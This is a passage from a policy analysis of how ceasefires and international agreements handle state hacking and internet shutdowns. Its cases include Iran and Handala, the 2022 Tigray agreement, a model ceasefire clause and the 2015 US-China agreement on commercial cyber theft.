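The older precedent is the nuclear deal of July 2015, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. In November 2015, the *New York Times* reported a surge in Iranian espionage, citing American officials and security companies. Hackers had broken into the email and social media accounts of State Department staff who worked on Iran. Yet commentators often cite the deal as proof that diplomacy can reduce hacking. The same newspaper reported in February 2019 that Iranian hackers had become much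 less active after the deal, in an article about a new wave of attacks that followed Trump's withdrawal from it in 2018.

Iranian hackers overwhelmed the websites of 46 financial institutions, mostly American banks, in a campaign that ran from late 2011 to mid-2013. American prosecutors later charged seven men who worked for companies that served Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). No comparable disruption of American targets is publicly known from the period between the 2015 nuclear deal and the American withdrawal, but Iranian hackers were still stealing research from universities. According to a March 2018 indictment, they compromised 144 American universities between 2013 and the end of 2017 for clients that included the IRGC.

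So the claim is roughly right about disruption and wrong about espionage. Even for disruption, the timing doesn't match the deal well. The attacks on the banks stopped about two years before the deal, and before the interim agreement of November 2013. In February 2014, while the interim agreement was in force, hackers wiped computers at the Las Vegas Sands casino company, and American intelligence blamed Iran. A few months earlier, the company's owner had suggested that the United States explode a nuclear weapon in the Iranian desert as a warning.

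The nuclear deal set no limits on hacking, so its terms cannot explain Iran's restraint. More likely, Iran wanted sanctions relief and did not want to give the deal's opponents in Washington a reason to wreck it. It was less careful elsewhere. In late 2016 malware wiped computers at several Saudi government agencies, and security researchers suspected Iran. Similarly, in April 2026 Handala announced a pause in hacking against the country Iran was negotiating with, but not against Iran's enemy in the region.

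### Gaza in 2012 and what the counts measure

The best-known measurement of hacking around a ceasefire comes from Cloudflare, an American company that shields websites from attack. It had Israeli and Palestinian customers, including Israeli government sites, when Israel and Hamas were fighting in Gaza in November 2012. Cloudflare's *Ceasefires Don't End Cyberwars* (2012) reports that attacks on both sides' websites rose significantly after a ceasefire took effect at 19:00 GMT on 21 November.

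The chart behind this finding covers only attacks that flood a web server with so many page requests that real visitors cannot get through. It combines about a week of data from an unspecified number of Cloudflare customers' sites, and Cloudflare gave no figures for the rise. The company also did not try to establish who was responsible. The activist collective Anonymous claimed many of the attacks on Israeli sites, and unaffiliated "vigilante hackers" claimed some on the Palestinian side.

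Because Cloudflare could not name the attackers, its data cannot show that either party broke the ceasefire. The terms probably did not cover the attacks. Israel agreed to stop hostilities in Gaza by land, sea and air, and the Palestinian factions agreed to stop hostilities from Gaza, so neither promise covered a supporter of either side hacking from Europe. The data does support the narrower conclusion that hackers who sympathise with one side do not stop just because the armed groups have.

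Much of the argument about whether hacking goes up or down after a ceasefire comes from comparing counts of different things.

| Count | What it records | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers' claims | What groups say they have done | Publicity: a group may exaggerate, or stay silent about a success it wants to keep |
| Blocked traffic | Attempts that a defender's equipment stopped | Which customers the company has, and how it separates attacks from ordinary traffic |
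| Confirmed intrusions | Break-ins that a victim or a government has acknowledged | How hard people look, whether victims report, and how long investigations take |

Handala's hack of the American jails shows how much these counts can differ. The group told Reuters that it had sent bomb threats to "prisons across the United States". Officials confirmed threats in three jails, one each in Texas, Iowa and Oklahoma, according to *Handala hackers steal US inmate data, send bomb threats across multiple states*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Handala also shared about 130 gigabytes of data as proof and named two companies it had compromised. One of them, Prodigy Solutions, would neither confirm nor deny a breach, though it had told officials in two states about a cybersecurity incident. The other denied that the hackers had targeted it. Anyone counting Handala's claims would record a national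 campaign rather than the three jails where officials confirmed threats. Equipment like Cloudflare's might have detected nothing, because the hackers seem to have got in through a supplier.

The count of confirmed intrusions is the most reliable of these, but intrusions can take years to become public. An Iranian hacker got into the control system of a small dam in Rye, New York, in 2013, and the public learned of it at the end of 2015. The agencies' statement of 30 June 2025 was accurate about what they had seen, but six days into the ceasefire was too soon to conclude that nobody had broken in. For the same reason, nobody will know for some time how much Iranian hackers did quietly during the ceasefire of 2026.

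### When Iran answers for Handala

Whether an operation by Handala can breach Iran's promises depends partly on the law of state responsibility. Lawyers usually start from articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. These are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law. Articles 4 and 7 make a state responsible for its own organs, such as its ministries and armed forces, even when officials exceed their orders. Article 8 makes it responsible for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and Article 11 for conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own.

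Under Article 8, the International Court of Justice requires "effective control", a stricter test than the "overall control" that decides whether a war is between states. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua and helped them choose targets, but was not responsible for their abuses because it had not controlled the operations in which they committed them. The court confirmed the test in a 2007 case about the Bosnian genocide. Holding a state responsible for hacking under this test requires showing that it directed or controlled the particular operation.

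If Handala is only a name that intelligence ministry officers use, Iran is responsible under Article 4 for everything Handala does. The American government and several security companies hold roughly this view. Researchers at Check Point, an Israeli security company, attribute Handala to a unit of the ministry that also attacked Albania's government under another name. But in April the Associated Press described the group as operating independently of Tehran, then listed it among Iran's proxies in the next sentence. Handala claims that some of its members are Lebanese, which would be consistent with a mixed group of officers and recruits and does not rule out control by the ministry.

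For recruits, Article 8 would apply, and the most interesting evidence is Handala's announcement that it had paused on orders from the "highest leadership". If that meant Iran's leaders, the group admitted that they could tell it to stop, but not that they had chosen Stryker as a target. The phrase could also mean Handala's own leaders, and a group that depends on publicity has reasons to sound as though it takes orders from Iran's leaders. A former American official told Defense One that Tehran does not always have good control of the groups that support it, so it is risky to assume that it ordered everything they do.

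A famous precedent for Article 11 is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran by students in November 1979. The International Court of Justice did not treat the initial seizure as Iran's act, but it did treat the occupation as Iran's once the country's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, had approved it and decided that it should continue. Iran's government has not adopted Handala's operations so clearly. Press TV, the state broadcaster, has called the group "heroic" and repeats its claims, as in *Handala hacker group publishes selfie images of 700 Israeli ‘security’ personnel* (2026). But such praise is not a government decision to adopt an operation, and the commission's commentary distinguishes adoption from mere approval.

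Iran could be in breach even without controlling Handala. In the embassy case the court also held Iran responsible for failing to protect the building before Khomeini spoke. States have a general duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to harm another state, although they disagree about how far it covers hacking. To invoke this duty against Iran, the United States would have to show that the hackers worked from Iranian territory and that Iran knew about them and could have acted.

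On the published evidence, Handala is more likely than not a front for the intelligence ministry, but the United States would struggle to prove that in court without releasing intelligence it prefers to keep secret. A ceasefire requires less proof, because the other side only needs to know whether someone in Tehran can make the group stop. The April announcement suggests that someone could, at least for the attacks Handala wanted people to notice. If so, its attacks on Israel continued because whoever gave the order had not told it to stop them.

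## Agreements that name digital conduct, and model clauses for new ones

Neither Minsk II nor the 2026 texts between the United States and Iran mention digital conduct, so applying them to hackers means relying on their general wording. The November 2022 agreement that ended a civil war in Ethiopia came closer, because it led to the reconnection of a region that had been offline for two years, but its text does not name the internet or telephones either.

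### The Tigray agreement

The war between Ethiopia's federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), which ran Tigray, a northern region of more than five million people, began in November 2020. The Internet Society, a non-profit that tracks shutdowns, dates the first restrictions on phone and internet service to 4 November, hours after the prime minister declared a state of emergency. Officials accused the rebels of deliberately damaging the networks, while critics accused the government of using access to them as a bargaining chip.

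Article 7 of the African Union's *Agreement for Lasting Peace Through a Permanent Cessation of Hostilities*, signed in Pretoria on 2 November 2022, required the Ethiopian government to "expedite and coordinate the restoration of essential services" in Tigray within agreed timeframes. The article does not list the services, and the agreement sets no timeframe for restoring them. UN DPPA's *Addressing the Malicious Use of Information and Communications Technologies in Mediation Processes* (2024), a practice note for mediators, includes the internet and telecommunications among these services. That is a reasonable reading, since civil society groups had pressed the African Union to raise the internet shutdown in the talks. But the wording left the government room to argue that it could restore electricity and leave the internet off.

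Four weeks after the signing, Ethiopia hosted the UN's annual Internet Governance Forum. The country's innovation minister, Belete Molla, told the forum that internet service would return together with phones and electricity but that there was "no timeline", according to Africanews' *Ethiopia offers no date for end to blackout in Tigray region* (2022).

Service returned slowly, and because the parties had never set a deadline, nobody could show that the government was late. By January 2023 the state-owned operator, Ethio Telecom, had reconnected 27 towns and cities and repaired 981 of the 1,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable damaged in the war, according to Capacity Media's *Ethio Telecom ‘restores service to 27 towns’ after ceasefire*. A government spokesperson soon put the number at 51 towns. Phones worked in much of the region, but many people still had no internet or only a slow 2G connection,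 according to *After years in the dark, Tigray is slowly coming back online* by the digital rights organisation Access Now. Faster 4G service reached four cities in November 2023, according to Fana Broadcasting Corporate's *Ethio telecom launches 4G internet service in Tigray region* (2023).

The agreement's monitors were not much help with the promise to restore services, because that promise is in Article 7 and their task was to monitor Article 3, on hostilities. Article 11 provided for a team of up to ten African experts, and the African Union (2023) announced on 4 January that all of them had arrived in Mekelle, the regional capital. Their procedure would suit hacking fairly well, though. When the experts find a violation, they tell the party concerned to correct it, and the African Union convenes a joint committee only if the party has not done so within 24 hours.

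Article 3 may also cover hacking. It requires an end to "all forms of hostilities", including covert acts of violence, sabotage and the use of proxies to destabilise the other party. Wiping a telephone exchange's computers is sabotage in the ordinary sense of the word, but copying documents is not, and a hidden foothold that has done no damage probably isn't either. The drafters surely had bombs and armed bands in mind, as the Minsk negotiators had patrols in mind when they banned sabotage in 2020. But the Ethiopian list does not tie sabotage to a front line, and its mention of proxies partly addresses the problem of control.

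The agreement did not last. *AU redeploys monitoring team to Tigray amidst renewed clashes* (Endale, 2026) reports that the African Union's monitors returned to Tigray in February 2026 after what the organisation called an "administrative break". On 9 September Human Rights Watch's *Rising Tigray Tensions Test African Union* (2026) called for the monitors to report publicly on whether the parties were complying. Two weeks later the war and the blackout resumed. The Citizen's *Heavy fighting, internet disruption as Ethiopia conflict rages* (2026) reports that people in Tigray rushed to buy alternative SIM cards after the main telecoms provider went down. By 25 September NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, had confirmed a disruption in northern Ethiopia from network data, according to Polity's *Internet disruption seen in war-hit northern Ethiopia, web monitor says* (2026).

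### Why a shutdown is easier to check than an intrusion

A government that shuts down its own network uses control it already has, whereas a cyber operation depends on unauthorised access. The effects can look the same to users, but an outsider can check a promise to end a shutdown far more easily than a promise to stop hacking.

NetBlocks maps in real time the numerical addresses that a country's devices use to connect to the internet, so it can see when a group of them drops out and when it comes back. It then classifies the outage and looks for network patterns typical of a deliberate cut. Cloudflare, whose figures on Gaza measured attacks on websites, also publishes internet traffic data that can reveal a blackout. The test in Tigray was even simpler, because relatives abroad phoned home and got an answer for the first time in years.

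No comparable test exists for an intrusion. An intruder who wants to keep hidden access to a power company leaves the electricity on, and a scan from outside shows a healthy network. Monitors would need the company's records and access to its machines to look for the intruder, and a search that found nothing would not prove the network was clear. Few governments at war would let foreign inspectors search their power grid, since the inspectors would learn where it was weak.

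It is also easier to identify who is responsible for a shutdown because, as UN DPPA points out, the authority that controls the territory and its telecommunications usually orders it. But most measurements cover a whole country, so a shutdown in one region is hard to track, as the Internet Society notes in its account of a blackout in Amhara, next to Tigray, that began in August 2023. (The Pretoria agreement did not help Amhara, because the government had promised to restore services only in Tigray.) Part of Tigray's outage also came from physical damage, the 1,800 kilometres of broken cable, whoever caused it.

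But the dispute over the cause mattered less because the government had promised working services, whether its own officials had shut them off or the TPLF had cut the cables. An observer only had to check whether the phones worked. Negotiators could apply the same idea to hacking by having both sides promise to help restore a failed service, which does not require settling who broke it.

Politics is the larger obstacle. Many governments consider shutdowns a matter for their own law and security services, so a ceasefire that covers them can look like foreign interference. In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, and for the first time pledged to "refrain from Internet shutdowns and measures that target Internet access". An early draft referred to international law, but states disagreed over whether to mention international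 or national law, and the final version mentions neither. A government can therefore still argue that its own statutes permit a particular shutdown.

The commitment has not visibly reduced shutdowns in wars. Access Now counted 74 conflict-related shutdowns in nine countries in 2023, and the Paris Peace Forum gives its figure for 2025 as 114 in 14 countries, the most on record. Some of the rise may come from better counting.

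Shutdowns can also get in the way of a truce. Brokers of an informal ceasefire in Myanmar's Rakhine state in December 2022 told UN DPPA that a blackout there had complicated the talks. Leaders of the Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group, had trouble reaching their field commanders to discuss the terms.

### What other ceasefires say

Campaigners often claim that ceasefires ignore the digital side of war. The Paris Peace Forum's report says that "almost no" ceasefire or peace agreement refers to offensive cyber operations or internet shutdowns. The Forum published the report in July 2026 on a web page that drops the "almost". Solomon and Popken (2025), in *For True Peace, Ceasefires Must Address Digital Warfare, Too*, make the narrower claim that no ceasefire had prohibited attacking the internet, slowing it down or taking civilians offline. They say the Tigray agreement came closest to doing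 so.

Several well-known texts fit that description. The table paraphrases the terms that come closest to covering hacking and shows how they would apply to a hack that cuts off the other side's electricity.

| Agreement | Nearest terms | Would they cover the power cut? |
|---|---|---|
| North and South Korea, September 2018 | Stop all hostile acts in every domain, including land, sea and air | Arguably, because of "every" |
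| Libya, October 2020 | Stop hate speech and hostile media campaigns, including on websites | No |
| Ethiopia and the TPLF, November 2022 | End sabotage, covert violence and the use of proxies | Probably |
| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | Stop firing and military action on land, in the air and at sea | Probably not |
| Armenia and Azerbaijan, initialled August 2025 | Do not use force or interfere in each other's internal affairs | Only if it counts as force or interference |
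| Cambodia and Thailand, October 2025 | Do not use force; avoid spreading false information; cooperate against online scams | Only if it counts as force |

The Korean agreement has the broadest wording, but its detailed measures dealt with artillery drills, no-fly zones and guard posts. By the end of 2022 South Korea had counted seventeen violations by the North, such as shells landing in buffer zones and drones crossing the border. UN investigators listed a theft from the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb in March 2019, six months after the signing, among North Korea's suspected hacks. Theft from a company may be too ordinary a crime to count as a "hostile act", but the two governments seem to have treated hacking as a separate matter, as Ukraine and the European Union did under Minsk II.

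India and Pakistan never published a joint text of their ceasefire understanding. Their senior military officers reached it by phone, and India's foreign secretary announced it. A lawyer would probably read the announcement's list of land, air and sea as excluding everything else. A few days later, police in the Indian state of Maharashtra said that attacks on Indian websites had fallen but not stopped, and that some came from Bangladesh and Indonesia, which were not part of the understanding.

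Hacking was part of the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, according to UN DPPA, but the treaty text the two countries initialled five years later doesn't mention it. The Cambodian and Thai accord does mention online crime, because gangs run large fraud operations from compounds in the region, but it treats the gangs as a matter for the two countries' police and has no rule about either army hacking the other.

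Clauses on what people say online are more common. Conciliation Resources' *Including digital technologies in peace agreements*, which Govinda Clayton, Maude Morrison and Sean Kane wrote for mediators, lists national or local ceasefires in Kenya, Libya, South Sudan, Syria and Yemen that have simple provisions on harmful social media use. The Libyan text mentions "websites" and sets up a sub-committee to carry out the clause. These provisions may have had little effect. According to Global Observatory's *Adapting Peacemaking to Conflict in the Digital Age* (2025), nobody has systematically monitored the clauses in Kenya, Libya, South Sudan or Ethiopia, and limits on cyber operations in ceasefires remain "untested".

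The claim holds for hacking in all six texts in the table, but they are a small sample out of hundreds, and an obscure local truce may contain an exception. The claim is less true of digital conduct in general. The closest thing to a ban on hacking between states is the 2015 agreement between China and Russia, which UN DPPA describes as containing provisions on cyber non-aggression. The two governments signed it in peacetime, when they were on good terms.

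### Proposals for a digital ceasefire

*Cyber Ceasefires*, a 2021 paper by Sean Kane and Govinda Clayton, proposed writing restraints on offensive cyber operations into agreements to stop armed conflict. UN mediators and the Swiss university ETH Zurich held an expert workshop on it in 2022, and the UN practice note of December 2024 grew partly out of that workshop.

The note recommends starting small, for example by having the parties acknowledge, in talks or in writing, that hacking or shutdowns are happening, and perhaps declare that they mean to stop. This avoids a long argument over definitions. But even an acknowledgement can be hard to get. Russia still denies the operations against Ukraine's power grid, and UN DPPA warns that intelligence agencies may refuse to admit what they do or to take part in the talks.

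The note then suggests banning operations expected to injure or kill civilians or damage civilian infrastructure, and possibly those that undermine essential services such as public communications. It points negotiators to the existing UN norms on critical infrastructure for wording. It advises against raising the subject at all unless hacking or shutdowns seriously harm civilians, impede life-saving aid or significantly affect the conflict. For a full peace agreement, it suggests that the parties remove malware they have planted in each other's networks. That would require an army to reveal where it had got in, and the other side could not know whether the list was complete.

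The note recommends that monitoring aim mainly "to manage incidents and prevent escalation" rather than to identify the culprit. In practice this could mean a phone line between technical teams, or a meeting within a day of an incident, where one side can say that a failure was an accident or that it will investigate. This is realistic, given how long Western governments took to blame Russia for the Ukrainian power cuts. But a party that used these channels and kept hacking would face little pressure to stop.

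The OSCE's monitors under Minsk II had no cyber teams. CSIS's *Securing the Digital and Orbital Frontiers in Ukraine* argues that any force monitoring a ceasefire in Ukraine should have them attached.

The phrase "digital ceasefire" comes from a separate effort that Access Now leads. *Digital ceasefire*, which first defined the term, applies it to violence by military and paramilitary forces against information and communications infrastructure or through cyber activities. The parties may also promise reasonable measures against similar acts by third parties. Access Now warned against treating every harmful act online as an act of war, because governments could use that idea to justify military control of the internet.

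By October 2025, when the Paris Peace Forum hosted a discussion with Access Now, the working definition had expanded to "all digital hostilities" through or against digital systems, networks and infrastructures. Participants called it a strong starting point, although some thought this scope might be overly aspirational. The new definition would presumably include Handala's hacks, the Bank Sepah outage and the false alerts on Ukrainian phones, and perhaps a soldier's abusive post. The earlier definition is narrower. For example, an intelligence ministry's hackers are neither military nor paramilitary, so only the optional promise about third parties might cover them. It is also doubtful that cutting off a bank's customers counts as violence.

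The earlier definition is the better basis for a clause because a negotiator can at least tell what it is about. Its main weakness is the word "violence", which revives the disagreement among states over what counts as an attack. A list of protected services would avoid much of that disagreement, since the parties would only have to agree that services such as electricity must keep running.

The Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, where Solomon and Popken work, has been writing a *Digital Ceasefire & Deescalation Handbook* for mediators. The discussion in Paris contributed to the handbook, and according to the Forum's July 2026 report, the Center would launch it that year.

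### A separate agreement or an annex

Negotiators can put rules on hacking in the ceasefire itself, as a clause or annex, or in a separate agreement, which has room for detail. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation, has helped parties sign separate agreements on social media in Nigeria, Indonesia, Thailand, Kosovo, and Bosnia and Herzegovina. Nobody has yet done the same for hacking in a war. UN DPPA and Conciliation Resources both warn that leaders may treat a separate agreement as less important and never take it on as their own.

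The bigger worry is that a hack could endanger the ceasefire. Ceasefires traditionally impose few duties, on the theory that a short list is harder to break. A rule against hacking would be easy to breach and hard to check, and a side that wants to resume the war could use a breach as its excuse. Participants in the Paris discussion saw a separate agreement as one answer, provided the parties state that breaking one text does not break the other. This would require a second negotiation and new enforcement bodies. Participants thought an annex was more likely in practice.

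Other experts at the meeting replied that the parties constantly violate ceasefires, with or without rules on hacking. They asked whether an agreement without such rules is weaker because it leaves out part of what civilians live through.

A ceasefire clause on hacking could give a government a pretext to return to war, but this risk is easy to exaggerate. A government that wants to resume fighting can usually find a reason, and the American truce with Iran, which had no rule on hacking, collapsed over drone attacks on ships. The more serious danger is that one side mistakenly blames the other for something a volunteer or a criminal did. Leaving hacking out of the ceasefire does not remove that danger, because an angry government can still call a hack a hostile act. A clause that requires the two sides to talk first may even reduce it. The same clause can also say that a hack does not end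 the truce, so the two sides do not need a separate agreement for that.

### A model clause

A short clause on these lines might read:

> Neither party shall use computers or networks to interrupt or damage the electricity, water, hospitals, telephone service or public warning systems of the other party, wherever they are. Each party shall stop anyone under its control, or working from territory it holds, from doing so. If one of these services fails and a party suspects a breach, it shall notify the monitors. The other party shall answer within 24 hours and give any help it can to restore the service. A breach of this article does not by itself entitle either party to resume fighting.

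The clause bans certain results, so it would apply whether a person or an AI model carried out the operation. The 2015 power cut in Ukraine would clearly have breached it. The false alerts on the Ukrainian and Russian phone apps would also have breached it if the parties had promised to control the hackers who sent them.

The ban on damage would not have covered the hidden access the hackers had beforehand. Banning access too would close that gap on paper, but it would also ban spying, and neither side would comply or be able to tell whether the other did. The ban would also not cover the Bank Sepah outage or the attack on Ukrainian railway ticketing. The parties could add banks and railways, but they would then have to decide whether to include other services, such as payroll companies and petrol stations.

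The words "wherever they are" suit a general ceasefire. A local truce like the one in Kherson would need a narrower clause tied to the evacuation, and much of what happened to the two phone apps would then not breach it.

Responsibility for hackers would cause the most arguments. The second sentence would oblige Ukraine to act against DC8044 and probably oblige Iran to act against Handala. But Russia could still deny responsibility for Hitcore, and an agreement between Iran and the United States would not cover Killnet.

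A party could meet the 24-hour deadline with a one-line denial. The duty to help would also be hard to carry out, because no Ukrainian power company would have let Russian engineers into its control room in 2015. Help would have to be more limited, such as handing over technical details of the malware or ordering a group to stop. Even an uninformative reply has some value if it gives officials on both sides a day to check the facts before anyone fires.

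The last sentence of the clause would be the first that the parties found hard to uphold. Under Article 40 of the Hague regulations, a serious violation allows the other side to denounce a ceasefire, so the parties would have to say whether their clause overrides that right. If a hack shut down a hospital and patients died, no government would accept that it had to keep to the truce. The drafters could make an exception for operations that kill people, but the two sides would then argue over whether the patients would have died anyway.

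The clause needs an addition for civil wars. It protects services "of the other party", so a government that switched off the phones in a rebel region could say that the network was its own. For Tigray, the clause would also have had to require whoever controls the network to keep it running throughout the region, repair it by a fixed date and give technicians safe passage. The Pretoria agreement included a version of the promise to repair, but no date.

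## The 2015 agreement between the United States and China on commercial hacking

Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced an agreement in Washington on 25 September 2015 in which each government promised not to steal business secrets by hacking to help its own companies. Each kept its freedom to hack for other reasons. The agreement therefore bans hacking for a particular purpose, while the model clause above bans certain results whatever the purpose. It is also a rare case in which somebody counted intrusions both before and after the promise.

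### What the presidents promised

Each government agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, with the intent of giving "competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The presidents signed no treaty. Each government published its own list of what they had agreed, and the passages on hacking in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) match almost word for word.

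The other promises were confidence-building measures. Each side would promptly answer the other's requests for information or help over malicious cyber activity. Each would also cooperate, as far as its own laws allowed, with requests to investigate crimes, collect evidence and deal with attacks coming from its territory. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well the two sides had answered, with a hotline for problems that arose between meetings. The presidents also welcomed that year's report by the UN experts, which contains the eleven norms.

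China listed four bodies that would join the dialogue, including the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service. It did not include the People's Liberation Army, although American prosecutors had charged five of the army's officers in May 2014 with stealing trade secrets. CSIS's *Moving Forward with the Obama-Xi Cybersecurity Agreement* describes the army's role in hacking as still "walled off" from discussion.

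Beijing agreed under pressure. In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions over hacking, and by summer newspapers were reporting that he was ready to use it against Chinese companies and officials. According to Segal and Laskai in *A New Old Threat*, sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first state visit, so Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate.

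### What the promise left alone

The agreement did not prohibit ordinary espionage. American officials blamed China for stealing some 22 million records from the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, and a repeat of that theft would not have broken the agreement. Washington held that all states spy for national security, but that stealing from a foreign company to help a domestic rival is unfair competition. An article in War on the Rocks that autumn called this distinction "nearly unique" to the United States. It suits a government that spies a great deal but has no national champions to supply with stolen secrets. In China, where the state owns many large companies, national security and commercial advantage are harder to separate.

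The United States had not proposed the rule against commercial hacking to the UN experts, probably because it expected China and Russia to block it, according to The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 1* (2017). China then accepted the rule in its 2015 agreement with Obama, and repeated it in agreements with Britain, Australia and Canada and in a G20 statement.

Some thefts serve both military and commercial purposes. A stolen weapon design, for example, can help an army and also bring profit to the factory that builds the weapon. Segal and Laskai note that the promise might therefore not protect defence contractors, or companies whose technology has both civilian and military uses. The promise did not cover pre-positioning, because its aim is not to steal trade secrets.

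### FireEye's count

The main measurement comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, whose subsidiary Mandiant had in 2013 publicly traced years of corporate theft to Unit 61398, a PLA unit in Shanghai. The report covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, from early 2013 to May 2016. It counts a compromise whenever a group got into a victim's network remotely, and it found 262, of which 182 were in American organisations and 80 in organisations elsewhere.

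FireEye published the monthly totals as a chart without numbers. Segal and Laskai give one value from it, and FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) and MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) give others.

| Month | Active compromises | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 | Segal and Laskai |
| September 2013 | Just over 70 | MIT Technology Review |
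| April 2014 | More than 70 | FCW |
| Start of September 2015 | About 10 | MIT Technology Review |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 | FCW |

About nine-tenths of the decline came before the presidents announced the agreement. FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year earlier.

The chart almost certainly counts a long intrusion again in every month it lasted, because the first three months in the table add up to about 200, out of 262 compromises in the whole study. A fall could therefore mean that there were fewer break-ins or that victims were removing intruders sooner. FireEye could also see only the networks of its customers and of companies that called it in. Oren Falkowitz, a former National Security Agency (NSA) analyst, told The Christian Science Monitor (*Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?*) that the sample was too small to establish a rise or a decline.

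The more basic limit is that FireEye's total mixes government victims with private ones and military secrets with commercial ones, so it does not measure the conduct that the presidents had banned. FireEye's Laura Galante told Fortune (2016) that it was hard to know whether the intruders worked for the state and whether their motives were economic.

The fall in hacking from China was probably real. The directors of the NSA and the CIA, who had their own sources, also reported less of it in 2016. FireEye sold protection against hackers, so it had little to gain from reporting a decline, except as an excuse for poor results. Wieczner (2016), in *What FireEye's Stock Crash Says About Hacking*, reports that the company had blamed the Chinese lull for weak financial results the year before.

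Hacking of companies continued after the agreement. FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company until March 2016, apparently to steal them. Others installed backdoors, but FireEye did not see them steal anything. The presidents had set no test for compliance, and when FireEye's report came out, an American official told Reuters that the government was "still doing an assessment" of whether China was complying (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016).

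### Why the hacking fell

The agreement cannot have caused a decline that began a year earlier, but its negotiation may have contributed, since Reuters reports that the steepest drop came in the summer of 2015. FireEye thought China might have wanted to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit.

American pressure fits the dates better. The indictment of the five officers came in May 2014, just as the decline began, and the threat of sanctions came during the steep drop of the following summer. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, credited both, along with the embarrassment caused by his company's 2013 report. But two matching dates in a single chart are weak evidence, particularly when other things were changing in China.

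One of them was Xi's campaign against corruption in the army. Some of Unit 61398's work for companies may have been moonlighting. According to the indictment, a state-owned company had "hired" the unit to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. James Lewis of CSIS told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping its promise because it wanted to modernise the army and reduce corruption, and that the loss fell on individual companies and army units rather than on the country. This would explain why Xi could give up commercial theft so easily. The army's reorganisation is a weaker explanation. A FireEye manager suggested it had caused an "administrative lull", but the new force that took over the army's hackers was created on 31 December 2015, when the monthly count was already low.

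The hackers may also have learned to hide. Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, imagined that their superiors had told them to steal only what was worth stealing, and to do it less obviously. Better concealment probably explains some of the fall, but there is a good argument that it doesn't explain most of it. While Chinese hacking of American companies declined, other security companies saw more of it in Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. One group, known as Mirage, seems to have moved from American energy companies to Russian government offices. If the hackers had become better at hiding, they should have been harder to detect in those countries too.

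Most likely, American pressure and Xi's own plans for the army both reduced the hacking, and the agreement recorded a decision China had mostly made already. FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, Daniel McWhorter, held roughly that view. The promise still has some value, because a public commitment makes that decision harder to reverse.

### The charges of 2017 and 2018

In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, a maker of satellite navigation equipment. In July 2018 Lewis still thought the deal was holding, but he warned that the trade war could break it (Mitchell, 2018, *CSIS' Lewis*). That November the NSA's Rob Joyce disagreed. Asked whether China was violating the agreement, he answered, "We think they are", but added that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015 (Reuters,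 *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*). Both statements can be true, because China could have greatly reduced its theft and still be breaking its promise to end it.

The formal accusation came on 20 December 2018, when the Justice Department charged two men with working for a group called APT10 in association with the Ministry of State Security. The group had broken into managed service providers, companies that run other companies' computer systems, and through them reached clients in at least a dozen countries. Rosenstein said in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* that this violated the 2015 commitment. The same day, the secretaries of state and homeland security, Pompeo and Nielsen (2018), wrote more cautiously in *Chinese Actors Compromise Global Managed Service Providers* that the United States was "concerned" that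 the hacking violated the commitment. Britain's foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, said that the hacking went against China's promises to Britain and the G20 (Hong Kong Free Press, 2018).

Pompeo and Nielsen also dated the campaign to "at least 2014". If they were right, it continued through the quiet years. A count like FireEye's might easily have understated the campaign, because one break-in at a service provider can open the networks of many clients.

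China's foreign ministry denied the accusations in a statement carried by Global Times, saying the government had never stolen trade secrets or supported anyone who did. The ministry called American network theft from foreign governments, enterprises and individuals "an open secret", according to South China Morning Post's *China accused by US and allies of 'massive hacking campaign'*. Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks had made that charge hard to dispute, at least as it concerned foreign governments. But American spying on a foreign company breaks the 2015 promise only if it is meant to help American companies, a distinction that the United States drew and that protects its other spying.

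Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return of commercial hacking. China may never have meant to stop, and may have used the lull to move the work from the army's easily detected hackers to the more skilled ones of the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have concluded that it had little left to gain from restraint once Donald Trump had imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. Atkins (2021), in *Creating Restraint in Cyberspace*, argues that Washington's threats had also become less clear. In 2015 China could avoid sanctions by settling a single dispute, but in 2018 Washington attached the same economic punishment to more than 100 other trade demands.

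### Volt Typhoon

The most serious Chinese hacking of the following years did not involve trade secrets. From mid-2021, a state-sponsored group that Microsoft named Volt Typhoon broke into communications, transport, water and other organisations on the American mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. Microsoft and the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand exposed the group on 24 May 2023. Microsoft judged with medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis (Bamber and Shelley, 2026, *Major Cyber Incident*). In February 2024, American agencies judged with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure, because its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary spying.

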